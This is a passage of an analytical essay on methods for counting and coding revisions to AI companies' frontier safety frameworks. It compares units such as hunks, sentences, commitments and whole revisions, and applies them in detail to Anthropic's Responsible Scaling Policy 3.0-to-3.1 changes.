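In version 1.1, Meta twice stated its duty not to release high-risk models, each time with a different trigger. In the table of thresholds, a model is high-risk if it provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario. In the section on evaluation, Meta would withhold a model that provided significant uplift towards a "catastrophic outcome". In March 2025, Meta changed the trigger in the second passage to "a threat scenario" without announcing the edit.

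Meta uses "catastrophic outcome" to mean a harm such as the spread of biological weapons. A threat scenario describes how someone might cause that harm, for example a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta points out that completing a scenario doesn't necessarily make the outcome possible, because other barriers may remain.

The direction of the edit depends on how the coder reads the old text:

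- If the table already settled the matter, nothing changed, and Meta only corrected an inconsistency. The introduction supports this reading, because it too defines the high threshold by threat scenarios.
- If the sentence on evaluation had its own force, the edit looks like a tightening, since a model can help with a scenario before it brings the outcome within reach.
- The edit could also be mixed. A model might help to cause a catastrophe in a way that Meta had not written up as a scenario, and only the old sentence would have covered that.

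On the text alone, the first reading seems at least as good as Zhu's view that the edit is material, but a coder can reach the first reading only by assembling the record. Someone who compared only the two versions of the sentence would see a new trigger and have no reason to look at the table. Under either reading, the edit affects at most one duty, because the other measures for high-risk models, such as limiting access to a core research team, already depended on the table.

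Another edit in the same file affects far more, because it took models that only match the frontier out of scope and so narrowed every duty that applies to covered models. Zhu traced 49 commitments from this version. Meta's text had been inconsistent here too, since the glossary already defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones.

A third edit changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the criterion that an outcome must be new. The old text listed the respects in which it had to be new (scale, actor and cost), and the new text gives them as examples. Zhu codes the edit as immaterial, but it arguably lets more outcomes qualify, which would slightly widen the whole framework.

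### One edit or nine duties

A coder can count a changed definition once, or once for every duty that depends on it.

| Edit | Counted once | Counted for every duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | 1 loosening | 9 loosenings |
| OpenAI exempts derived models | 1 loosening | 1 to 6 loosenings |
| DeepMind drops "2x" and "can or" | 1 loosening | at least 3 loosenings |
| Meta changes the trigger for non-release | 0 or 1, direction disputed | 0 or 1, direction disputed |
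| Meta drops models that match the frontier | 1 loosening | up to 49 loosenings |

The choice of counting rule can determine whether a revision appears to mostly loosen or mostly tighten a policy. The footnote change was the only change Anthropic listed for version 2.2 of its policy, so the loosening share is 100% under both rules. If Anthropic had also tightened two unrelated duties, counting the footnote once would give one loosening and two tightenings, a loosening share of 33%. Counting every duty the footnote affects would give nine loosenings and two tightenings, a share of 82%.

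The argument for counting every duty is that the result should not depend on where a developer puts its exceptions. If Anthropic had written the exclusion of insiders into each of the nine duties, nobody would object to counting nine loosenings. Counting a changed definition once rewards a developer for making its largest changes in the glossary. It also gives removing a whole class of models from a framework the same weight as Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions.

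The argument for counting a changed definition once is that the developer made one decision. If nine duties depend on the definition, coding each of them does not give nine independent pieces of evidence about whether the developer is loosening its policy, and a coder who misreads the definition will get all nine wrong. The number of dependent duties also reflects drafting style, so counting each one makes a developer that uses a defined term throughout its framework seem to change more than one that uses it twice.

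Counting every duty has no obvious stopping point either. In July 2026 Anthropic revised a threshold in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the companion document, to match a change it had made to the RSP sixteen days earlier. A coder who counts every duty that relies on a definition would have to decide whether to include duties in a second document.

Counting each edit once seems the better rule for totals, mainly because two coders are more likely to agree on what the developer edited than on everything that depends on it. The study should also report how many duties each edit affects, which it can do if the coder has noted which edit caused each difference between records. The insider footnote would then appear as one loosening that affects nine duties, and a reader who prefers the other rule could recalculate the share.

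## Policy events, sections and whole revisions as units

A researcher who chooses a unit larger than any duty, such as a section of the framework or the whole revision, doesn't have to decide how many duties an edit affects. Headings and publication dates mark these units, so a coder can find them without interpreting the text. But a large unit often contains both edits that tighten the policy and edits that loosen it, so the coder needs a rule for giving it a single code. Political scientists who study what governments do have dealt with similar problems since the 1990s.

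### One topic for each bill or hearing

The Policy Agendas Project tracks which subjects the US government deals with and how its attention shifts over time. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones created its original codebook. *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project* (Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin 2015) dates the project to the early 1990s and reports that researchers have since used its method in Britain and other European countries, Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the state of Pennsylvania. The international successor is the Comparative Agendas Project. *Gone Fishing* (Bevan 2015) calls that name a misnomer because it covers about two dozen projects with different funders and goals. All of them measure attention to policy topics.

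The unit of analysis depends on the source. In most U.S. Policy Agendas Project datasets, it is a policy event, something an institution did on a particular date, such as a bill, a congressional hearing or an executive order. The bills dataset contains 463,929 bills from 1947 to 2016. Congress had already separated the bills, so nobody had to decide where one ended and the next began.

With other sources, the researcher has more choice of unit. Since the 1960s Congress has often divided long laws into titles, each on a separate topic. The project has one dataset of laws and another of titles, so a law with six titles counts once in the first and six times in the second.

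The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *State of the Union Address Data Codebook* (2015) divides the president's speeches into quasi-statements, which the project also calls quasi-sentences. Each is the text between punctuation marks such as full stops and semicolons. The Manifesto Project uses the term "quasi-sentence" for a different unit. In the codebook's example, a president mentions housing, minimum wages and natural resources in clauses separated by semicolons, which makes three units. The same words would make one unit if commas replaced the semicolons.

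Each unit gets exactly one topic. The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) has 20 major topics and the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* has 21, and each has 220 subtopics. The coder picks the predominant policy area, which may differ from the area suggested by the group a policy helps or the instrument it uses. For example, a hearing on mental health programmes for veterans is coded under mental illness, and a change to the mortgage tax deduction under mortgages.

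The American project also has rules for units without a predominant topic:

- If a unit covers several subtopics within one major topic, such as water pollution and air pollution, it gets that topic's "general" code.
- If it covers two major topics equally, it gets the one with the lower number. A bill on drinking water (701) and hydroelectricity (802) counts as drinking water. The project calls this guideline arbitrary and rarely uses it.

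When each unit has one topic, the shares of all topics add up to 100%. A researcher can then compare health's share of hearings in two decades, or compare its share of hearings with its share of bills. Shares also help when the source changes. The articles in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly account of the work of Congress, have varied in length and number, so the U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *CQ Almanac Codebook* advises researchers to use proportions instead of absolute counts.

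The rule hides secondary topics, since the hearing on veterans' mental health is not counted under veterans' affairs. The project therefore advises anyone looking for every case on an issue to also check related subtopics and the "general" codes.

Topic codes also don't record direction. The subtopic for voting rights includes both the free mailing of registration forms, which makes voting easier, and purges of the voter rolls, which can make it harder. A rise in that subtopic would mean that Congress had paid more attention to voting rights, whether to expand or restrict them.

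Sorting the changes to safety frameworks by topic gives the same kind of result. Governance accounts for 86 of the 480 material changes (including additions) in Zhu's twelve version pairs, more than any other category. Triggers and mitigations follow with 69 each. These counts indicate where developers have revised most, but not whether governance has become stricter. Sorting by topic would be even less informative with the whole revision as the unit, because most revisions affect evaluation, security and governance at once, and a coder would have to put nearly all of them under "general".

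### Density and intensity

Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill, who study how governments dismantle policies, use coarse units that do record the direction of change. They measure density and intensity, and count a reduction in either as dismantling. Density is the number of policies in a field and the number of instruments used to pursue them. Intensity is how demanding those instruments are, which depends mainly on the level they set and how many cases they cover.

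In *Measuring environmental policy change*, Knill, Schulze and Tosun apply these measures to clean air policy and use them to help explain air pollutant emissions. The table gives simplified examples from that field, with possible equivalents in a safety framework.

| Measure | Clean air policy | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | pollutants and sources that the government regulates | risk domains that the developer covers |
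| Number of instruments | emission limits, bans, taxes | evaluations, audits, pauses |
| Intensity: level | how much a plant may emit | how capable a model must be before safeguards apply |
| Intensity: scope | which plants the limit covers | which models the framework covers |

A single revision can raise the number of policies and lower their intensity. Version 2 of Meta's framework increased the number of risk domains from two to three, which added to the number of policies. It also replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, which lowers intensity if Zhu is right to treat that change as a loosening.

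The distinction between density and intensity also suggests that developers were making more commitments while weakening many existing ones. In the eight revisions for which developers published an account, they added 151 commitments and removed or relocated 39. Density therefore rose, if each commitment counts as an instrument. Meta made 57 of the additions, but the other 94 still outnumber all the removals and relocations. Among the commitments that stayed in the framework with a material change, 148 became weaker and 54 stronger, so intensity seems to have fallen. The loosening share doesn't show this pattern because it combines the 39 removals and relocations with the 148 weakened commitments and leaves out the 151 additions.

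Equating commitments with instruments is a rough approximation, because some additions may be minor or may partly replace what a developer removed. Density and intensity are also only one way to measure rules. *Regulation and its metrics* (2025) compares this approach with two others, using the EU's regulation of credit rating agencies. Each captures different aspects of regulatory change, and the article recommends choosing among them on theoretical grounds instead of using one for every purpose.

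Bauer and Knill also recognise dismantling by default, in which a government leaves a policy alone while it loses its force, for example by not raising a benefit in line with inflation. Coders can't detect this by comparing two texts, whatever unit they use. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind assesses its capability levels relative to "widely available" models. If other developers release stronger models, a new DeepMind model may become less likely to reach a level, even though the text of the framework is unchanged.

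### Sections with opposed changes

To code by section, the researcher matches each section of the old version with its successor and looks for material changes inside it. When they all go in one direction, the code is obvious. For the other sections, the researcher could adopt any of these rules:

- **Any loosening.** The section is a loosening if it contains at least one. This extends Zhu's rule for mixed commitments to a larger unit.
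- **Majority.** The section goes in the direction of most of its changes, and the researcher reports ties separately.
- **Mixed code.** Every section with opposed changes gets a third code and stays out of the loosening share.
- **Predominant change.** The coder decides which change matters most, much as coders of bills decide which topic predominates.

Suppose a developer revises its evaluations section. It tests models more often, covers one more risk and keeps its records for longer, but it also stops using outside testers and publishes less detail. The section counts as a loosening under the first rule, a tightening under the second and mixed under the third. Under the fourth, the result depends on how important the coder thinks outside testing is.

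The first two rules also distort the overall balance in different ways. If each change has the same independent chance of being a loosening, the chances for a section with five changes are as follows.

| Chance that one change is a loosening | Section is a loosening under "any loosening" | Section is a loosening under "majority" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 90% |

Under the first rule, a revision that mostly tightens can look as if it loosens almost everything. The majority rule preserves the direction but exaggerates the imbalance, turning 40% into 32% and 75% into 90%. In practice, changes within a section probably tend to go in the same direction, which would reduce both distortions.

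The majority rule seems better for totals, provided the study also reports how many sections had changes in both directions. The any-loosening rule suits purposes such as listing sections for a regulator to read closely, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed loosening. Zhu also regroups changes by section, but only to recalculate how much developers disclosed, so the rules there do not determine whether a section was loosened or tightened.

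Sections can also be hard to match across versions by heading. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, so the contents of an old section could end up in two places. Zhu assigns a changed commitment to its section in the old version and an addition to its section in the new one. This works for counting, but the units then come from two different tables of contents.

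### Sixty-five fixed criteria

Researchers can avoid matching sections by asking the same questions of every framework. In work from SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, producing 780 scores. They took the criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

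Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that does not mention a practice gets 0%, one that partially addresses it gets 25%, and one that describes it in substantial detail gets 75%. Wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than "we will". Two researchers produced the first scores and two others reviewed them for consistency. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%.

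xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues scored the affected criteria again. They identify these changes as the reasons for lower scores:

| Change | Criteria with a lower score |
|---|---|
| xAI dropped its commitment to external red-teaming of safeguards | outside verification of deployment measures; outside replication of evaluations; external auditors |
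| xAI used "may" in place of firmer wording | outside verification of deployment measures; external auditors; escalation procedures; information sharing |
| DeepMind removed the list of sources for its monitoring after release | monitoring of mitigations |
| DeepMind made updates to safety cases discretionary | monitoring of mitigations |
| DeepMind defined its capability levels less precisely | risk thresholds; risk tolerance |
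| DeepMind allowed comparisons with competitors' risk to justify deployment | risk tolerance |
| DeepMind stopped naming its three governance councils | advice and challenge |

xAI therefore scored lower on five criteria and DeepMind on four. After the revisions, their overall scores were 16% and 20%. Zhu, counting by commitment, found 17 loosenings in each of the same two revisions. The two methods do not simply differ in how finely they divide the text. xAI's retreat from external red-teaming lowered three scores, while DeepMind's two separate changes to monitoring and safety cases lowered the same one.

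Stelling and colleagues list no improvements for either revision, although Zhu found ten tightenings in xAI's and seven in DeepMind's. Some of these may have been too small to raise a score or may have fallen outside the criteria. A reader can't calculate a loosening share from the list, because it covers only changes that lowered scores.

Small changes also tend to disappear in the overall score. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a fall from 50% to 25% on one would lower the total by 0.4 percentage points. Five such falls would lower it by about two points, less than the gap between DeepMind and xAI. The actual weights differ, but a researcher who wants to detect a revision should look at the individual criteria.

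A fixed list of criteria is less sensitive to drafting style than a count of statements. If Anthropic drops its "Audits" provision, the count can fall by anywhere from one to ten statements, but the number of criteria about audits stays the same. The list can also reveal an old omission that a comparison of the two latest versions would miss. OpenAI's Beta framework had a workstream for identifying new categories of risk. No developer now scores above 10% on looking for unknown risks, and every later round of scoring will show this gap until someone fills it.

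Style still has some influence, since describing a practice in more detail can raise the score. The more serious drawback is that the list of criteria determines what counts as a change. A developer could abandon a practice that none of the 65 criteria covers and keep the same score. It might also keep its score after loosening a practice that the criteria do cover, because Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework includes a process, not how good that process is. They acknowledge that a developer could score well for defining thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. Raising a threshold, which is a clear loosening, might therefore leave the score unchanged.

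### One vote per revision

The coarsest unit is the whole revision, which is coded once, as tightening or loosening. Under a majority rule, nine of Zhu's twelve version pairs (75%) count as loosenings, which happens to equal the loosening share for individual changes.

The agreement is a coincidence, because giving each revision one vote leaves out how much the developer changed. Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, with 56 loosenings and 4 tightenings, counts the same as xAI's revision of February 2025, with a single loosening. Meta's revision counts as a tightening by 13 to 11, and recoding one tightening as a loosening would have tied it. Its 57 new commitments don't affect the vote unless the researcher also counts additions.

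Counting each revision as one vote also gives more votes to developers that revise often. xAI has four of the twelve, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have one each. If each developer's changes were pooled into a single vote, six of the seven developers would count as loosening, all except Meta. DeepMind's two revisions cancel each other out when counted separately, but together they contain more loosenings than tightenings.

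Counting by revision also hides the importance of each change. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. A count by revision includes this removal in a single unit, which counts the same as a revision that only made testing slightly less frequent.

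One reason to use the vote is statistical. The same people often made dozens of the 306 changes that Zhu traced at once and for the same reasons, so treating the changes as independent makes the evidence for a general trend look stronger than it is. If each revision were equally likely to tighten or loosen, at least nine of twelve would loosen about 7% of the time. The vote therefore gives only moderate evidence that developers tend to loosen their frameworks. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because several of the revisions come from the same developer and there is no particular reason to expect an even balance.

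Zhu's main count of twelve pairs leaves out seven others, two of which have a known direction. Anthropic's revision from 2.1 to 2.2 excluded more insiders from its security standard, and its revision from 3.0 to 3.1 contained four loosenings and no tightenings. With these two included, 11 of 14 revisions loosened a policy. Even if the other five all tightened, loosening revisions would still be a majority, at 11 of 19. But this calculation gives a change to one footnote the same weight as OpenAI's 30 loosenings.

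A researcher must also decide what counts as a revision. Counting only labelled versions excludes Meta's unlabelled edit of March 2025, which narrowed the scope of the entire framework. If every replaced file counts, the total will include corrections to a spelling and a broken link. Of the nine files that developers replaced without a new label, Zhu found material differences only in Meta's.

### Units in monitoring and law

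People who watch frameworks for other reasons also choose units, often without saying so. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs notable edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Its unit is the logged edit, which is useful for alerting readers because they can look at one entry and check what changed. But a count of entries also depends on which edits the monitor found and considered worth logging. As Zhu points out, the Watchtower does not define a measure or report how reliable its entries are, so it would be a poor source for a loosening share.

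California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification after a "material modification", but the law does not define that term. Zhu reads the term as applying to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu's definition of a material change applies to each commitment. Microsoft's move from discussing its framework every six months to every twelve is a material change in Zhu's study, but it is much less certain that it materially modifies the whole framework. Anthropic's version 3.0 contains 86 material changes, counting additions, but could be a single modification with a single justification. It is also unclear how the law treats a series of small edits that would be material only in combination.

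Under the EU's Code of Practice, the update is the unit that triggers a duty. Signatories must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also assess the framework at least once a year. According to Zhu, neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to list every changed commitment, so developers can choose how much each item in their account of the changes covers.

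The five traced revisions with an itemised account contain an average of about six material changes per item, although some of those changes appear in no item.

| Revision | Items | Material changes, with additions | Changes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 11 | 79 | 7.2 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 12 | 42 | 3.5 |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 7 | 81 | 11.6 |
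| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 6 | 21 | 3.5 |

A researcher could use these items as units and finish in an afternoon, but many of them don't show the direction of the change. Microsoft describes its move to yearly discussions as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader couldn't tell from that item alone whether the discussions had become more or less frequent.

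Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction. This would effectively make the commitment the legal unit. Regulators would then have to define "commitment" and say when one sentence contains two. Otherwise, developers could shorten the list by merging changes. Developers would also be coding their own revisions, so Zhu wants the list in a form that readers can check against the text.

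That check requires both versions. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog for four versions, from December 2025 to July 2026, but Zhu found that the portal hosting the framework no longer had the three earlier texts. A reader can count the items in the changelog but can't compare them with the changes Anthropic made.

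## One revision counted with every unit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it 37 days later. Both texts are still public, so a reader can check any count of the changes between them. Most of the policy stayed the same, which makes it possible to trace how every edit is counted under each unit of analysis.

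Zhu traced 61 commitments in this version pair. Of these, 56 had not changed materially, four had loosened and one was new. Zhu also counted 15 hunks in the redline, which are the continuous marked edits that comparison software produces. Anthropic lists only two clarifications and some smaller edits on its history page.

### What Anthropic changed

Five passages contain edits that could affect what Anthropic has to do.

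| Passage | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold (section 1) | a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | models could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or there is "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" |
| Internal models in a Risk Report (section 3.1) | significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models" | significant risks "beyond those posed by models that are covered by a prior Risk Report" |
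| Internal feedback on Risk Reports (section 3.4) | "Separate internal reviewers will provide comprehensive feedback" | "We will solicit comprehensive internal feedback"; "We may also use this feedback to improve or refine the report itself" |
| Definition of "highly capable" (section 3.6) | could "fully automate, or dramatically accelerate" top research teams' work in several fields | "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D" |
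| Pausing (Appendix A) | no such text | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |

The AI research threshold used to have one test and now has two, either of which is enough. The added test is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of its whole research staff at a cost within a factor of five. This makes the policy more demanding because models can reach the threshold in another way.

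It is harder to judge whether the doubling test became stricter or looser. Anthropic used to compare progress with the average rate from 2018 to 2024, and now compares it with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If that rate is higher than the old average, the threshold is now harder to reach, and if it is lower, easier. Anthropic also added a condition that automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling. An extra condition usually makes a threshold harder to reach, but "plausible" is a low standard, and the old text required Anthropic to determine that a model could cause the acceleration.

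In a new footnote, Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes 9-fold progress. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress. If doubling researchers' productivity made progress only 50% faster, the year would bring 9^1.5 = 27-fold progress instead of 81-fold. A coder who had read version 3.0 as referring to productivity would therefore count the footnote as a loosening.

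The edit about Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular public assessments of its models' risks, both strengthens and weakens the requirements. Suppose the last report covered an internal model riskier than any public one, and Anthropic now has a second internal model that is equally risky. Version 3.0 required the next report to cover the second model because it is riskier than the public models. Under version 3.1, the next report can leave it out because an earlier report already covers a similar model.

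Suppose instead that Anthropic has released a riskier public model since the last report and has an internal model of the same risk. The internal model was out of scope under version 3.0 because it was no riskier than the public one, but it is in scope under version 3.1 because it is riskier than anything in an earlier report. The change is therefore mixed, and no finer unit can separate the two effects because they come from the same few words.

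The change to internal feedback is more clearly a loosening. Version 3.0 guaranteed comments from reviewers separate from the report's authors. Anthropic now has to ask for feedback, but it doesn't promise that anyone will give it or that the people it asks will be separate from the authors. The sentence about using the feedback only permits something Anthropic could presumably do already.

Anthropic must get an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0's definition of that term included models that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics or weapons development, although Anthropic was evaluating only AI research "for now". Version 3.1 narrows the definition to AI research. This change may have no practical effect until Anthropic would have started to evaluate the other fields.

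The last edit is to a list of situations, defined by what competitors do, in which Anthropic will delay development or match competitors' safeguards. Anthropic now adds that these commitments "do not preclude" caution in other situations, where it would strongly consider pausing.

### From fifteen hunks to five changes

Zhu classifies six of the 15 hunks as editorial: the version number, the date, the changelog entry, "one permissive sentence", and two one-word insertions ("with" in the introduction and "standards" in section 1). The other nine hunks make up the five material changes.

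The revision has more hunks than changes because comparison software starts a new hunk wherever unchanged words separate changed ones. In the sentence on feedback, "We" replaces "Separate internal reviewers", "solicit" replaces "provide", and "internal" is added before "feedback". Because "will" and "comprehensive" stay in place, a word-by-word comparison produces three hunks, while a whole-sentence comparison produces one. The new threshold and its footnote are also separate hunks because they are in different places on the page.

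The number of hunks also depends on what the software ignores, so another program could produce a different total from the same two files. Version 3.1 has a new "Appendices" heading, a new line in the table of contents and four renumbered footnotes. None of these is in Zhu's list of editorial hunks, so the software presumably skipped them.

Zhu describes two of the five changes, those to internal feedback and to the comparison class for internal models. The other three are probably to the threshold, the definition of "highly capable" and the sentence on pausing, because no other passage has a substantive edit. If so, the sentence on pausing is the one addition, and the other four changes are the loosenings.

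The "permissive sentence" is probably the one that says Anthropic may use internal feedback. Dropping it as editorial is sensible, since it changes nothing. But under Zhu's codebook, statements with "may" count as commitments, so a coder who followed it literally would have recorded a second addition.

### The count for each unit

The table combines Zhu's published figures with new counts made directly from the two texts. The new counts leave out the cover, contents, headings, changelog and footnote numbers. They also use the same judgement of each edit in every row, so that differences between them come from the unit:

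- A mixed change is a loosening, as in Zhu's codebook.
- A new unit is an addition if it states something Anthropic will or may do, or creates another way to reach a threshold.
- A change is undecided if its direction depends on facts or readings that the text does not settle.
- Rewordings, explanations, examples and deleted text that survives elsewhere in the policy are not material.

Each unit needs a further rule:

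- **Hunk:** Zhu's count. The nine substantive hunks are undecided because a redline doesn't show direction.
- **Natural sentence:** a full stop or semicolon ends it. The coder pairs old and new sentences and counts each altered pair and each unpaired sentence once.
- **Quasi-sentence:** the same, but the coder splits a sentence that states two propositions.
- **Clause:** one for each verb, without infinitives and participles, if the clause is altered, new or gone.
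- **Commitment:** Zhu's count, followed by a new count that includes statements with "may".
- **Obligation:** edits to the same trigger count once, and statements that impose no duty are left out.
- **Section:** the smallest numbered section, or an appendix, with the direction of most of its changes. Additions decide the code only if nothing else in the section changed materially.
- **Whole revision:** one unit, with the direction of most of its changed obligations.

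| Unit | Source | Changed units | Tightenings | Loosenings | Additions | Undecided | Not material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunk | published | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Natural sentence | new count | 17 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Quasi-sentence | new count | 19 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Clause | new count | 37 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| Commitment | published | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commitment | new count | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
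| Obligation | new count | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Section | new count | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole revision | new count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Where the totals move

**Natural sentences.** Six of the 17 sentences come from the threshold, where Anthropic replaced one sentence with three and added three more in the footnote. Four come from the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic cut from four sentences to one. Feedback and pausing account for two each, the comparison class for one, and the one-word insertions for the other two.

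Nine of these sentences change nothing by themselves, including the insertions, the footnote's definition and example, and a deleted sentence in which Anthropic hoped to develop metrics for other fields. That deletion counts as no change because "hope" is not among Zhu's commitment verbs, though a stricter coder could call it a loosening. The three additions are the replacement test, the permission to use feedback, and the sentence on pausing. The doubling test is coded as undecided twice, for its new baseline and for the footnote on productivity.

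Only two sentences need splitting into quasi-sentences. In the new sentence on pausing, Anthropic calls reducing risk a top priority and says it would consider a pause. A deleted sentence from the old definition also combined two points, the focus on AI research and the test for it. Neither split adds a material change, so the total rises by two but the counts of loosenings and additions stay the same.

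Counting clauses instead of sentences more than doubles the total, from 17 to 37, mostly because the threshold is so detailed. The threshold has 12 clauses and its footnote has six, while the revision removes nine from the old definition of "highly capable". The only additional material unit is the requirement that automation explain the doubling, which is now coded separately from the baseline and whose code is also undecided.

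When the unit is the commitment, the replacement test, the doubling test and the footnote count as one commitment about when Anthropic considers the threshold met. The replacement test therefore no longer counts as an addition. The remaining change has one part that tightens and others whose direction is unclear, so the whole is undecided.

If the changes have been matched to the right passages, the new count of commitments differs from Zhu's in two respects. Zhu codes the threshold change as a loosening, while the new count leaves it undecided. Zhu also treats the permission to use feedback as an editorial change and leaves it out. Both counts use the same unit, so these are differences of judgement.

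When the unit is the obligation, the coder merges the threshold with the definition of "highly capable" because both set the trigger for the same duties. The combined edit narrows the fields of research that count and adds the replacement test, so it is a mixed change and, under Zhu's rule, a loosening. Merging turns an undecided change into a loosening without any new evidence about the doubling test. The coder also drops the permission to use feedback and the sentence on pausing, since neither binds Anthropic to a result.

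Counting the trigger once gives three changed obligations, but at least three duties depend on it. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted report, delay development while it has a significant lead, and match the safeguards of competitors that can show they have contained the risk. A coder who counted each duty separately would record at least five loosenings instead of three.

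**Sections.** The five substantive passages are each in their own section, and counting the word "with" adds the introduction as a sixth. If the coder used only top-level sections, the changes in 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6 would count as one, leaving four changed sections and one loosening.

**The whole revision.** One code covers everything. It is a loosening in Zhu's count as well, by four to none.

No row has any tightenings because every edit that plainly requires more of Anthropic is either counted as an addition or is part of a larger unit coded as mixed or undecided. Leaving additions out makes the loosening share 100% in every row except hunks, which has no share. Counting them as tightenings makes the share 50% for sentences, quasi-sentences and clauses, 60% for the new count of commitments, 80% for Zhu's, 75% for sections, and 100% for obligations and the whole revision. The revision could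 therefore look evenly balanced or one-sided. The balanced reading seems less convincing because one of the three additions counted as tightenings is the permission to use feedback.

### Anthropic's description and Zhu's coding

Anthropic gives two accounts of the same revision. On the history page, it lists two points, the threshold and the freedom to pause. In the policy's own changelog, it adds a third, the use of internal feedback. It calls the changes mostly clarifications in both places, but in the changelog it concedes that the edit to the threshold "involves some substantive changes".

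Anthropic lists three points and Zhu lists five changes, and the choice of unit explains one of the two extra changes. Anthropic treats the threshold as a single point, which presumably includes the definition of "highly capable", while Zhu seems to count the definition separately because it governs external review. A coder who counts obligations would count the threshold and the definition together, as Anthropic does.

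The edit to the comparison class for internal models explains the other step, and the choice of unit makes no difference here. Every unit smaller than the whole revision records the edit separately (unless the coder merges all of section 3), but Anthropic does not mention it in either account. Anthropic may have considered it a minor edit for style or clarity. Zhu seems right that it is material, because the two versions can require a report to cover different models.

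Anthropic and Zhu both appear to treat the text on pausing as one item, but they disagree about whether it is new. Anthropic says it was always free to pause, which is correct, since nothing in version 3.0 prevented it. But a company that says it "would strongly consider" pausing has said slightly more than one that says it may pause. "Consider" counts as a weak commitment under Zhu's codebook, so the sentence qualifies as an addition. The sentence would fail the pledge researchers' requirement that outsiders be able to test a promise, because nobody outside Anthropic could tell how strongly it had considered a pause.

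The threshold is the hardest case. Zhu apparently sees it as a loosening and Anthropic as a clarification with some substance, but one could also argue from the text that it is a tightening. Dividing the threshold into clauses shows where the uncertainty is but does not remove it.

The redline shows both edits, but the reader still has to work out the direction of each. Zhu finds that a reader who had only Anthropic's prose accounts would learn about the edit to internal feedback but not its direction, and would learn nothing about the edit to the comparison class.

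## How splitting, merging and additions change the balance of tightenings and loosenings

Switching from sentences to clauses left the loosening share of Anthropic's version 3.1 at 100%, because no sentence or clause counted as a tightening. Most revisions contain changes in both directions, and for those, changing the unit can alter the balance as well as the total.

### Splitting one side more than the other

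Suppose that a revision has *L* loosenings and *T* tightenings, and that a finer unit divides each loosening into *a* units on average and each tightening into *b*. The share becomes

- Loosening share = *aL* / (*aL* + *bT*)

With ten loosenings and ten tightenings, loosenings make up 50% of the changes and the net count (tightenings minus loosenings) is 0. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the coder finds 30 loosenings and 10 tightenings in the same text, so the share of loosenings rises to 75% and the net count falls to −20.

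If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out and the share stays the same, but the net count still moves further from zero. Splitting every change into three would turn a net count of −2 into −6, even though the developer had changed nothing more.

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the share, so a reader can work out how uneven the splitting would have to be to reverse a result. Zhu's pooled data contain 230 loosenings and 76 tightenings of existing commitments. A finer unit would make the two counts equal only if it split the average tightening into about three times as many pieces as the average loosening. For Anthropic's revision from 2.2 to 3.0, with 56 loosenings and 4 tightenings, the factor is 14. Meta's revision has 11 loosenings and 13 tightenings, so loosenings would become the majority if the average loosening split into 1.2 times as many pieces as the average tightening.

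The two factors can differ because developers write some duties in more detail than others, as Anthropic did with its "Audits" provision. Meta's old measure for high-risk models was just "Do not release", while the text that replaced it sets out several conditions for a release. A coder who splits that change finely counts one loosening and perhaps three or four tightenings.

The most detailed parts of a policy are not necessarily the most important. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says it had defined its earlier safety levels closely and left the later ones "largely undefined". GovAI's review finds that the revision weakened the promise of stronger future safeguards but kept the existing ASL-3 protections. A coder using a fine unit will find many changes in the long passages on ASL-3 and few in the short ones on later levels, where the company gave up more.

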